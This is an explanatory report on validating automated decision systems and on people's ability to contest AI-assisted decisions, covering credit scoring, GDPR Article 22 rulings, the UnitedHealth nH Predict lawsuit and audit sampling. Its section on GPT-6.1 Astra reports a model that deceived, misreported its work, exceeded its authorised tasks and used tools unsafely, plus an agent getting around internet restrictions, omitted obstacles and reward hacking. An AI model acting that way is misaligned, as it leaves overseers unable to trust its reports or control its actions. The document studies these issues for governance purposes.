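A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose the model approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and 280 of them default, exactly as it predicted. If 60 per cent of the 3,000 refused applicants would also have defaulted, the lender wrongly turned away 1,200 people. If only 10 per cent would have defaulted, it wrongly turned away 2,700. The back-test gives the same result in both cases because it covers only people who got a loan. It therefore can't detect wrongful refusals, the error that matters most to applicants.

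The lender could look up refused applicants' later credit records, but these would cover only those who borrowed elsewhere, perhaps on different terms. A more direct method is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. If 20 out of 200 default, the true rate among refused applicants is probably between 7 and 15 per cent, and the lender is turning away many people who would repay. The experiment costs money, and borrowers are harmed by loans they can't afford. Limiting it to applicants just below the cut-off reduces both problems, but the lender then learns little about those further below it.

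The 2011 guidance says that when missing data rules out a back-test, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations and fully inform senior managers, but it does not discuss refused applicants. The lender's validation report should state that nobody has measured the error rate among refusals, because a board that reads only "back-test passed" would reasonably assume that somebody had.

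### What changes with language models and agents

A credit scorecard gives the same score each time it receives the same file, but a language model may not. If the model misreads a particular payslip in 10 per cent of runs, a validator who tries the payslip once will probably miss the problem. Running it 20 times gives her an 88 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. Repeated runs can also show that a decision is arbitrary. If the model recommends approval in 12 of 20 runs on the same file, the applicant's result depends partly on luck, even if each recommendation comes with a plausible reason.

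Open-ended tasks are harder to score than predictions of default, because a summary of an applicant's letter can be wrong in many ways, and two good summaries may share hardly any words. The validator can list the facts that a summary must include, count omissions and invented facts, and have two people mark a sample independently. If the markers often disagree, the error rate is of little use until they agree on what counts as an error.

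*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that a bank needs evidence about its whole application, including the data, the documents it retrieves, any decisions an agent makes, and the surrounding software. Vendors may offer a benchmark score instead, but a model could top a financial question-answering benchmark and still fail at the bank because the search tool retrieves last year's lending policy. The paper also recommends matching the evidence to the use, since an internal assistant needs less evidence than a system that supports credit decisions.

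When the model is an agent, the validator has to examine the steps it took as well as its final answer. For example, an agent might correctly confirm an applicant's job but contact her employer without permission, and a test that checks only the final answer would pass it.

Validation also goes out of date faster. The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year and fresh validation after material changes, but a rented language model may change several times a year, sometimes without notice. An agent can also change when someone gives it a new tool or rewrites its instructions, even if its model stays the same. The lender could tie each approval to a specific model version, tool list and set of instructions, so that the approval lapses when any of them changes. It could then run a short set of tests to decide whether the change needs a full validation.

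Banks may use AI agents to keep up with this work. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) argues that these agents must never have the authority to waive tests or approve models. It also warns against comparing a validator who has an agent with one who works by hand, because much of the gain may come from digital records and ordinary automated tests. The agent could get credit for repeating a discrepancy that those tests had already reported. In a fair comparison, both validators have the same records and tests, but only one has the agent.

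### Evidence that findings changed decisions

Validation reports show that validators wrote something down. To see whether they have influence, an assessor should compare what the business wanted to do before validation with what it did afterwards. These hypothetical entries from the lender's register of findings show the difference:

| Finding | What happened | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
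| The model misreads weekly payslips | The lender delayed the launch by six weeks, until a fix passed a retest | Strong |
| Error rates are high for self-employed applicants | The lender stopped using the model for them; no fix after 200 days | Good, though the remedy is slow |
| A page of documentation is missing | The vendor supplied it in five days | Almost none |
| Postcode changes decisions for low earners | The head of lending overruled the finding as "immaterial" and gave no figures | A warning sign |

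The time from finding to remedy is a useful measure, but it is easy to distort. If the lender closes eight minor findings in 30 days each and leaves two serious ones open for 400 days, the median for closed findings is 30 days. The report should include open findings and separate all findings by severity. It should also count a finding as closed only after someone has rerun the cases that failed, since a developer's written assurance doesn't show that the fault is gone.

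Managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule validators. A validator may have misunderstood the product, or the fault may affect only a handful of small loans. The assessor should check who made the decision, whether they stood to gain from the launch, and whether they gave a testable reason at the time. For example, if the head of lending had predicted that the postcode effect would change fewer than 10 decisions a month, the lender could count how many it changed. If the validators' overruled warnings keep proving correct, they are competent but have too little influence.

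Exceptions deserve the same attention. The 2026 text accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model, with suitable limits, before validation is complete. One such case means little, but if half the lender's models are in use on temporary exceptions that managers keep renewing, validation does little to control model use.

An assessor should also ask for a few draft reports, because the register would contain only the final wording. If a draft called for the lender to stop using the model and the final version "recommends further monitoring", she should find out who asked for the change.

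### Validators who never block anything

A validation team that has never stopped a model may have no power, or it may have so much power that developers fix serious faults before they submit a model. The record of final decisions would look the same in either case.

The number of models a team has reviewed also matters. Suppose one submission in ten has a fault serious enough to block. A team that has reviewed five models has a 59 per cent chance of never having seen such a fault, so a record of no blocks means almost nothing. For a team that has reviewed 40, the chance is about 1.5 per cent, and the lack of any block needs an explanation. Nobody knows the actual rate of such faults, and it will be lower if developers expect a strict review.

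If validators have never rejected a model, records from before developers asked for approval can help explain why. If validators have power, these records should show models that developers withdrew, designs they changed after an early meeting with validators, or uses they narrowed. If the first version of every model was approved unchanged, deterrence is a less convincing explanation, though the developers may simply be very good.

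A planted fault gives better evidence. With a senior manager's permission, the lender could submit a model that uses a field such as "sent to debt collection", which staff fill in only after a borrower defaults. The model would look very good on past data but fail on new applicants. If the validators miss the fault, they have a competence problem. If they find it and the approval committee, which doesn't know about the test, still wants to launch the model, the validators lack influence. The manager must then be able to stop the launch.

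A high rate of blocked models is also a poor target. It may mean that developers are careless, or that validators object to trivial faults because their managers count objections.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

Frontier AI developers also have people who test models before release, and their findings stopped the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was planned for October 2026, but on 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used outside tools when this was unsafe.

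Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. It had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

This is strong evidence, by the standard of the lender's register, that internal challenge at OpenAI can have consequences, because a finding stopped a specific product shortly before its launch. The timing was also commercially awkward. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the news came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference, the same day that its rival Anthropic launched a new model.

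The release decision is much weaker evidence about independent challenge, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and decided that the model had failed to meet it. Outsiders can't tell whether the safety team overcame opposition or whether senior managers already wanted to wait. The managers had other reasons to be cautious. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent using a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra got around its internet restrictions, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. The decision also concerned a public release, so it doesn't show that the testers could have stopped the company from using the model internally.

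Outside evaluators such as AISI and Apollo Research also test OpenAI's models, but having their results published gives them no power over a release. The press accounts of the GPT-6.1 decision attribute it only to internal tests.

According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

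That weakness resembles one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. It may be much milder in the new models, but the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much they improved on GPT-6.1. Without a threshold that OpenAI published in advance, outsiders also can't tell whether the new models met the same standard or the company lowered it.

A more encouraging outside result has come since then from the startup Gray Swan, whose tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the rate as 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. But reward hacking is a different fault from exceeding authority or leaving obstacles out of a report. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of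 recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification. If the court agreed, outside evaluators would gain some of the influence they now lack. They would still need enough access to find faults in the models, and income that did not depend on whether OpenAI liked their findings.

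## Testing whether people affected by a decision can contest it

A validator may need months to get a faulty model changed, and the lender keeps refusing people in the meantime. A refused applicant can try to get her own decision corrected sooner. She may also know something a validator couldn't find in the data, such as that a debt on her record isn't hers.

### What she needs

She needs four things, and her right to contest the refusal is only theoretical if any of them is missing:

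- She has to know that AI played a part. If the letter doesn't mention it, she may assume that someone read her file carefully.
- She needs reasons specific enough to dispute. She can't check "insufficient credit quality", but she can check "unpaid debt of £2,300 from March 2025".
- She has to reach someone with the power to change the result. A call-centre worker who can only read out the decision is no help.
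- She needs an answer in time and at a cost she can bear. Winning is little use if the seller has already sold the house to someone else.

The lender can test the whole process of contesting a refusal with a version of the seeded-error test. Ten volunteers apply with files that each contain a known mistake, such as a wrongly recorded debt. They receive the usual refusal letter and contest the decision using only the information in it. The tester records how many find the mistake, how many get the refusal reversed and how long it takes. The staff who handle appeals should not know which cases are tests. If eight volunteers give up because the letter doesn't mention the debt, the lender knows that the letter needs fixing.

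Refusal notices can fail in basic ways. *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply*, an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, estimates that 21 per cent of the refusals it covered at one insurer in 2023 broke at least one federal or state requirement. In the sample, seven notices lacked required contact details or were not in the patient's language, and six were late. The finding isn't specific to AI, but patients who can't read a refusal notice can't contest the decision, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

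### GDPR Article 22 and the European rulings

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

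The word "solely" lets organisations put a person at the end of the process and argue that Article 22 no longer applies, though European courts have made this harder.

The *SCHUFA* case (2023) began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her only general information about its method and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. It argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, she would have had no useful right against either company, since the bank didn't know how the score worked.

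In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A counterfactual letter could therefore satisfy the law even if, as in the postcode example, it leaves out a second cause. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

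In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. But Uber had not shown what qualified its reviewers to judge the cases, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side. By this standard, a reviewer who has 72 seconds per case might not be enough to take the lender's decisions outside Article 22.

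Later in 2023, after the drivers had won, a Dutch court found that Uber owed about €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two of them the explanations it had been ordered to provide.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports. Uber is appealing the fine, which it considers disproportionate, and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

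The fine shows that breaching Article 22 can have serious consequences, but it offers little guidance on nominal review, because the authority found no human involvement to assess. The Amsterdam ruling is a better precedent on that question. The fine also came six years after a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, and a fine doesn't repay a driver's lost income.

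Hennis argues that an organisation can't transfer the duty of human review to its software supplier, because the duty falls on whoever decides about the person. After *SCHUFA*, the supplier may be deciding as well as the lender. A refused applicant should therefore send her questions to both.

Article 22 may change, as the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would make clear that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it instead. People would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The AI Act amendments of July 2026 did not include this proposal.

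### Rights when a person takes part in the decision

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids the problem with "solely" because it applies whether or not a person is involved in making the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most stand-alone high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

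The lender therefore couldn't refuse to explain its decision just because a reviewer had signed the file. But Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to a new decision or even a hearing. She would have to use the explanation to challenge the decision under another law, or complain to an authority.

It is also unclear when an applicant can start using her right under Article 86. That article is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, but it depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them clearly does not apply until December 2027. Until then, she might have a right to ask about an AI system that the Act does not require anyone to tell her about.

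The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations now have more freedom to make such decisions, except where they use sensitive data, such as health records. But they must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result.

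The UK wording is better than "solely" because it makes the test depend on what the person contributed. It sets no minimum review time or share of errors caught, although ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The lender would have a good argument that its reviewer is meaningfully involved if it had measured her catching 75 per cent of errors, but with only her signatures it has very little evidence against a refused applicant who says she isn't.

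### The Houston teachers' secret scores

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers knew about their scores but could not check them. The Texas district rated teachers partly with software that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The software's owner, SAS, kept the method secret.

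The district did not check the scores itself. It conceded that a teacher could not recalculate her own score with the information available to her. The teachers' expert, who had much more access to the code than they did, could not reproduce the scores either.

Correcting a mistake was also difficult. The software compared teachers with one another, so rerunning the analysis to fix one score could change everyone else's. The district therefore had a reason to leave a known error in place. An assessor should ask whether the lender's system can correct one file without reprocessing the others, because an appeals team can't help if the software makes corrections impractical.

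The federal court ruled that the teachers had "no meaningful way" to ensure that their scores were correct and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. It did not order SAS to reveal its method. The judge noted that the district could respect the trade secret by not using the scores to dismiss teachers. The parties settled that year, and the district agreed not to base dismissals on scores that teachers could not verify.

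This was not a final judgment after a trial, and a private lender's customer couldn't use the same argument, because the constitutional right to due process applies to public bodies. But the same practical test can be applied to private lenders. An evaluator can give an affected person everything she would receive, along with an expert's help, and see whether the two of them can find a wrong result.

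### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

US health insurance has been the subject of a major lawsuit about contesting AI-assisted decisions, and it has unusually good data on appeals. Both the lawsuit and the data largely concern Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people, mostly aged 65 and over, who would otherwise use the public Medicare programme. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it.

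The families of several patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, in November 2023. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover after a hospital stay. The program estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing her with similar past patients. The families say that staff had to follow its estimates or risk losing their jobs, and that over 90 per cent of the denials were reversed on appeal.

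They also allege that when a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth would issue another denial, and she had to start again. If an appeal got close to the end of the four-stage process, they say, the company would pay so that no case became ready for court. Meanwhile, patients had to pay for their own care or go without.

UnitedHealth disputes the central claim. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said the tool is "not used to make coverage determinations" but helps families and care providers plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

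The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025, it dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims proceed, because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Patients normally have to complete the appeals process before they can sue. The judge waived this requirement, partly because the alleged loop of denials would make finishing the process futile. At that stage, a judge has to treat the allegations as true, so the ruling is not evidence that the loop exists.

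In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the design and purpose of the nH Predict tool, and on how the company's AI Review Board had overseen it. These documents could show whether the board was effective or merely existed. The order does not settle whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

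The families want to represent other patients in a class action. HEALTH CARE un-covered's newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reported in October 2026 that the court had not yet approved a class. Gene Lokken, after whom the case is named, was 91 when his coverage ended after about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, so even a complete victory would come too late to help him.

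### How many denials people appeal

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the ones appealed. Appeals therefore changed about 9 per cent of all denials.

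The figures are higher for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that, across 19 insurers in June 2024, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of these requests and denied 14 per cent of those, compared with 11 per cent where insurers handled requests themselves. The reversal rates for two other kinds of care come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* and a summary by the American Hospital Association.

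| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Skilled nursing facility, denied by naviHealth | Not reported separately | 97% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | Not reported here | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | Not reported here | 36% |
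| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

A high success rate on appeal suggests problems with the original decisions, but it doesn't give their error rate. The 97 per cent covers only the denials that people appealed, and it doesn't show which of them involved AI. Some first requests may also simply have lacked the right documents, according to KFF. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of care providers, therefore goes too far in treating the figure as showing how often AI tools get decisions wrong.

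A low success rate is just as ambiguous. The insurer may have made good decisions, or its appeals staff may be approving whatever their colleagues decided.

### What share of errors appeals correct

The share of errors that appeals correct depends on how many people appeal and on how many of the other denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, people appeal 0.2 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of those appeals succeed. These figures resemble the nH Predict complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Suppose also that only 5 per cent of the remaining denials are wrong:

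- People appeal 200 denials, and the insurer corrects 180.
- Of the 99,800 that nobody appeals, 4,990 are wrong.
- Appeals therefore correct 180 out of 5,170 errors, or about 3.5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every successful appeal corrects a real error and that the 20 failed appeals challenged correct decisions. The table shows the same calculation with other error rates and with KFF's figures for 2024.

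| Share of unappealed denials that are wrong | Errors corrected if 0.2% appeal and 90% succeed | Errors corrected if 11.5% appeal and 80.7% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 68% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 34% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 17% |

The insurer with the better success rate on appeal corrects far fewer of its errors because hardly anyone appeals. With KFF's figures, appeals might correct most errors or only a small share, depending on how many decisions were wrong, which appeals data can't show. An organisation that reports only its success rate therefore doesn't show what share of its errors it corrects.

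### Why people who appeal are not a random sample

People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case. A patient whose doctor is outraged by the denial will probably get help with the paperwork, while one who suspects the insurer is right may not bother. This makes the success rate of appeals higher than the error rate among all denials.

People may also fail to contest a clearly wrong denial because they are very ill, have no help or don't understand the letter. A loan applicant whose letter doesn't mention the mistaken debt may not contest the decision either, because she has no reason to think she would win.

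The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts checked every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases. They found that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. By comparison, about 75 per cent of appeals succeeded from 2014 to 2016.

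The two figures cover different years, and the 75 per cent includes appeals about payment as well as prior authorisation. An appeal can also succeed because it adds documents that were missing from the original file. Even so, the gap is too large to treat the success rate as an error rate.

The random sample also allows a rough estimate of how many wrong denials appeals corrected. Insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorisation requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of them on appeal. If 13 per cent of that year's denials were wrong, appeals corrected at most 44 per cent of about 195,000 wrong denials. That is much higher than 3.5 per cent, but more than 100,000 wrong denials would still have been left in place.

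The sample had 247 eligible prior authorisation cases, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*. If it had been a simple random sample, the true rate of wrong denials would probably be between 9 and 18 per cent. A few hundred files were therefore enough to estimate the rate to within a usable range.

### Re-examining refusals that nobody appealed

The lender can run the same test. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people a year, 200 appeal, and 120 of them succeed. It draws 400 files at random from the 9,800 refusals that nobody appealed and gives them to experienced underwriters who played no part in the original decisions.

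The underwriters should not see the model's score, the first reviewer's decision or any sign that the lender refused the applicant. The lender can mix in approved applications so that the underwriters can't assume every applicant was refused. Two underwriters should judge each file separately, and a third should settle disagreements.

Testers also need to define a wrong refusal. They can't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, so they should count a refusal as wrong if the lender used incorrect data or broke its own lending rules.

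Underwriters can't find every error from the file alone. If it contains someone else's debt, careful underwriters could all agree on the wrong answer. The lender should send some of the 400 people the data it used about them and ask them to correct it. Some won't reply, and they may differ from those who do, so the report should include the number who replied.

Suppose the underwriters find 20 wrong refusals, or 5 per cent. The Wilson interval gives a likely range of 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, which means about 320 to 745 wrong refusals among the 9,800. Together with the 120 successful appeals, this suggests that appeals correct between 14 and 27 per cent of the lender's errors, a share that can't be calculated from the appeals file alone.

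As with the weekly panel, the lender should take extra cases from groups such as the self-employed. If self-employed applicants make up 5 per cent of refusals, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 20 of them, too few for a useful estimate. The lender must correct for the extra cases when it calculates the overall rate.

Finally, the organisation should offer the 20 people a new decision, because measuring the errors without correcting them gives those people no remedy.

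### Whether fixing the system would help more people

Critics can make a good case that individual appeals are an inefficient use of staff time. If each of the lender's 200 appeals takes two hours, staff spend 400 hours correcting 120 refusals. Suppose the software misreads weekly payslips and causes 250 wrong refusals a year. A developer who fixes it in 100 hours helps more than twice as many people in a quarter of the time, including people who would never have appealed.

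In *Data Access and AI Explainability*, law professor Frank Pasquale describes businesses' worry that detailed rights to explanation would create expensive duties to document and explain decisions. He replies that economic studies tend to count the costs of these rights and only occasionally their benefits. One benefit is that unions and journalists use individual requests for data to uncover practices that affect many people.

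Whether a review is worth its cost also depends on what is at stake. An average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Several hours of review are easy to justify for a decision involving that much money, but harder to justify for a £200 overdraft.

The cost argument is strongest for faults that affect many people in the same way. Fixing the model won't remove an individual error, such as someone else's debt in one applicant's file. Appeals also help the lender find shared faults. If three applicants show that the software misread their weekly payslips, they have identified a problem that might not show up in the monthly accuracy figures.

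Appeals and repairs work best together. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2026 checklist on human intervention covers both appeals and root-cause analysis after failures. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the checklist, argues that repeated successful appeals should lead to a repair of the system, not only to corrections to individual decisions.

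An assessor can check whether this happens by choosing ten successful appeals and asking what the lender did after each one. After the first appeal about weekly payslips, the lender should have searched its past refusals for other applicants with weekly payslips, rerun their files and written to everyone whose result changed. If it corrected only the decision that was appealed, the other applicants are still wrongly refused and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

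A class action can force an organisation to carry out such a search. In October 2026, patients of the US insurer Cigna asked a California court to let them sue as a class of 3 million people over an automated tool that they say unlawfully denied their claims. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

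## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

A hypothetical bank rents a vendor's hosted model that recommends refusing 20,000 loans a year. A reviewer must approve each refusal before the letter goes out. The bank's compliance file is complete, with a policy, a role chart, training certificates, a signed log entry for every refusal, an assurance report from the vendor and a written appeals procedure.

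The bank then plants 60 wrong refusals among the real ones, and its reviewers catch 15. The vendor gives no notice when it updates the model. Applicants contest 0.3 per cent of refusals. The bank's board has to weigh these facts and decide whether to keep using the model.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

A good way to weigh a piece of evidence is to ask how likely the bank would be to have it if its oversight were worthless.

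| Evidence | What it can rule out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and role charts | Nobody has the job | The people named never read the files |
| Logs that review took place | Staff skipped the step, or approved files impossibly fast | The reviewer had no way to change the result |
| Records of what the reviewer saw | She lacked the file, the authority or the time | She had all she needed and missed the error |
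| Test results | Reviewers miss more than a stated share of the planted kinds of error | They miss other kinds |
| Errors found and corrected in live use | Something always blocks the route from noticing an error to correcting it | Many more errors got through |

Suppose half of all banks have good reviewers, meaning ones who catch most errors. If 98 per cent of those banks keep a complete file, and so do 90 per cent of the others, a complete file raises the chance that a bank's reviewers are good from 50 to only 52 per cent. If 90 per cent of the banks with good reviewers pass a seeded-error test, and 5 per cent of the others do, a pass raises that chance from 50 to 95 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a complete file is weak evidence whenever banks with poor reviewers can produce one almost as easily as banks with good reviewers.

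Test results and live corrections are hard to rank. A test gives a detection rate, because the testers know how many errors they planted. A live correction shows that the whole process worked for a real customer, but nobody knows how many other errors went unnoticed. An assessor should want both. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that auditors look for documented cases in which a company's safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision, and for products that the company released despite unresolved safety concerns.

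The PCAOB similarly ranks the ways auditors test a control, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and redoing the check independently. Asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works.

The bank should place outside reports in the table by what their authors did. Under the same standard, a report that describes a supplier's controls without testing them is no evidence of operating effectiveness, so the vendor's assurance report may be no better evidence than a policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI developers, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks, largely rely on the company's statements and cannot detect gaps between its documents and its practice. At the next, they spend months, repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether it followed its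 release procedure. A vendor could describe an audit at either level as independent.

### Why a complete log may not show that oversight was possible

The bank's log might show that a reviewer approved a refusal at 14:02:05 and that the letter went out at 14:02:10. If she had rejected the refusal, the letter may have stayed in the queue, or the software may already have been set at 14:01 to send it regardless of her decision. The log would look the same either way, so it couldn't show whether she was able to intervene.

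Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this into a general criterion. A record answers a question only if some procedure could work out the true answer from what the record contains. For yes-or-no questions about specific events, Janssen argues that the record needs two features:

- Labels that connect the events to the legal category in question. The log has to identify the click as a decision by a person charged with oversight, for example, and not just as "user action 4417".
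- The relation on which the answer depends. For the question of whether a person could intervene, this means whether she had authority at that moment and how long she had before the result became final.

Making a log tamper-proof doesn't help, because it only protects the information already in it. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help either.

The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a record can have both features and still be false or incomplete. The criterion also covers only findings about particular events, so even a perfect record of this kind would show that the reviewer could have stopped a refusal, but not how often she notices errors.

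Janssen plans to test the criterion by giving expert panels either a bare log, a log with information about how events are connected, or a fully labelled record, but the report has no results yet. Two different situations can clearly produce the same log, and showing this doesn't require an experiment. But it is unknown how many organisations have logs this bare, and Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if most already record the missing facts.

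Some of these facts have to be recorded at the time. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that she overrode it, but it may be unable to show what was on her screen, which version of the model she was using or whether she could still have changed the outcome. These are participants' opinions, but anyone can check them against their own system by trying to reconstruct an old case.

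*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, lists what a record of a human decision should contain: who decided and with what authority, what information they saw, what they decided and when, and any changes they made. The bank should add the model version and when the refusal became final. Storing these details costs little, and an assessor could then rule out several excuses for a missed error before paying for a test.

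### What 59 cases without a failure show

Auditors often want evidence that a control fails in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. If it failed in exactly 5 per cent, the probability that 59 randomly chosen cases were all sound would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. A tester who finds no failures in 59 such cases can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. With 58 cases the probability would be 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

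One failure changes the result considerably. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces a table from the US accountants' sampling guide, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 4.9 per cent for 60 cases with no failures and 7.7 per cent for 60 cases with one. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 cases to support the same claim as 60 cases with none. The tester has to choose her plan before she starts, because adding cases whenever she finds a failure makes the test too easy to pass.

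Fairly good controls will often fail this test. A control that fails in 2 per cent of cases has only a 30 per cent chance of getting through 59 cases without a failure. A single failure is therefore a reason to look further, not proof that the control is bad.

The auditor's definition of a failure matters more than the arithmetic. If a failure is a missing signature, 59 files with no failures show only that over 95 per cent of refusals are signed.

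Counting wrong decisions in ordinary files is better but can still mislead. Suppose the model is wrong in 2 per cent of its recommendations and the reviewer approves everything unread. There is a 30 per cent chance that 59 random files contain no wrong decisions, so she could pass without doing any work. The PCAOB warns auditors that they cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors and have to test the control directly. To test a reviewer directly, the bank needs files that it knows are wrong. If she catches 59 planted errors out of 59, the bank can claim that she misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors like those.

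The bank's reviewers missed 45 out of 60, so their true catch rate is probably between 16 and 37 per cent (Wilson interval). The sample is small, but under the same audit standard, concluding that a control is failing generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works.

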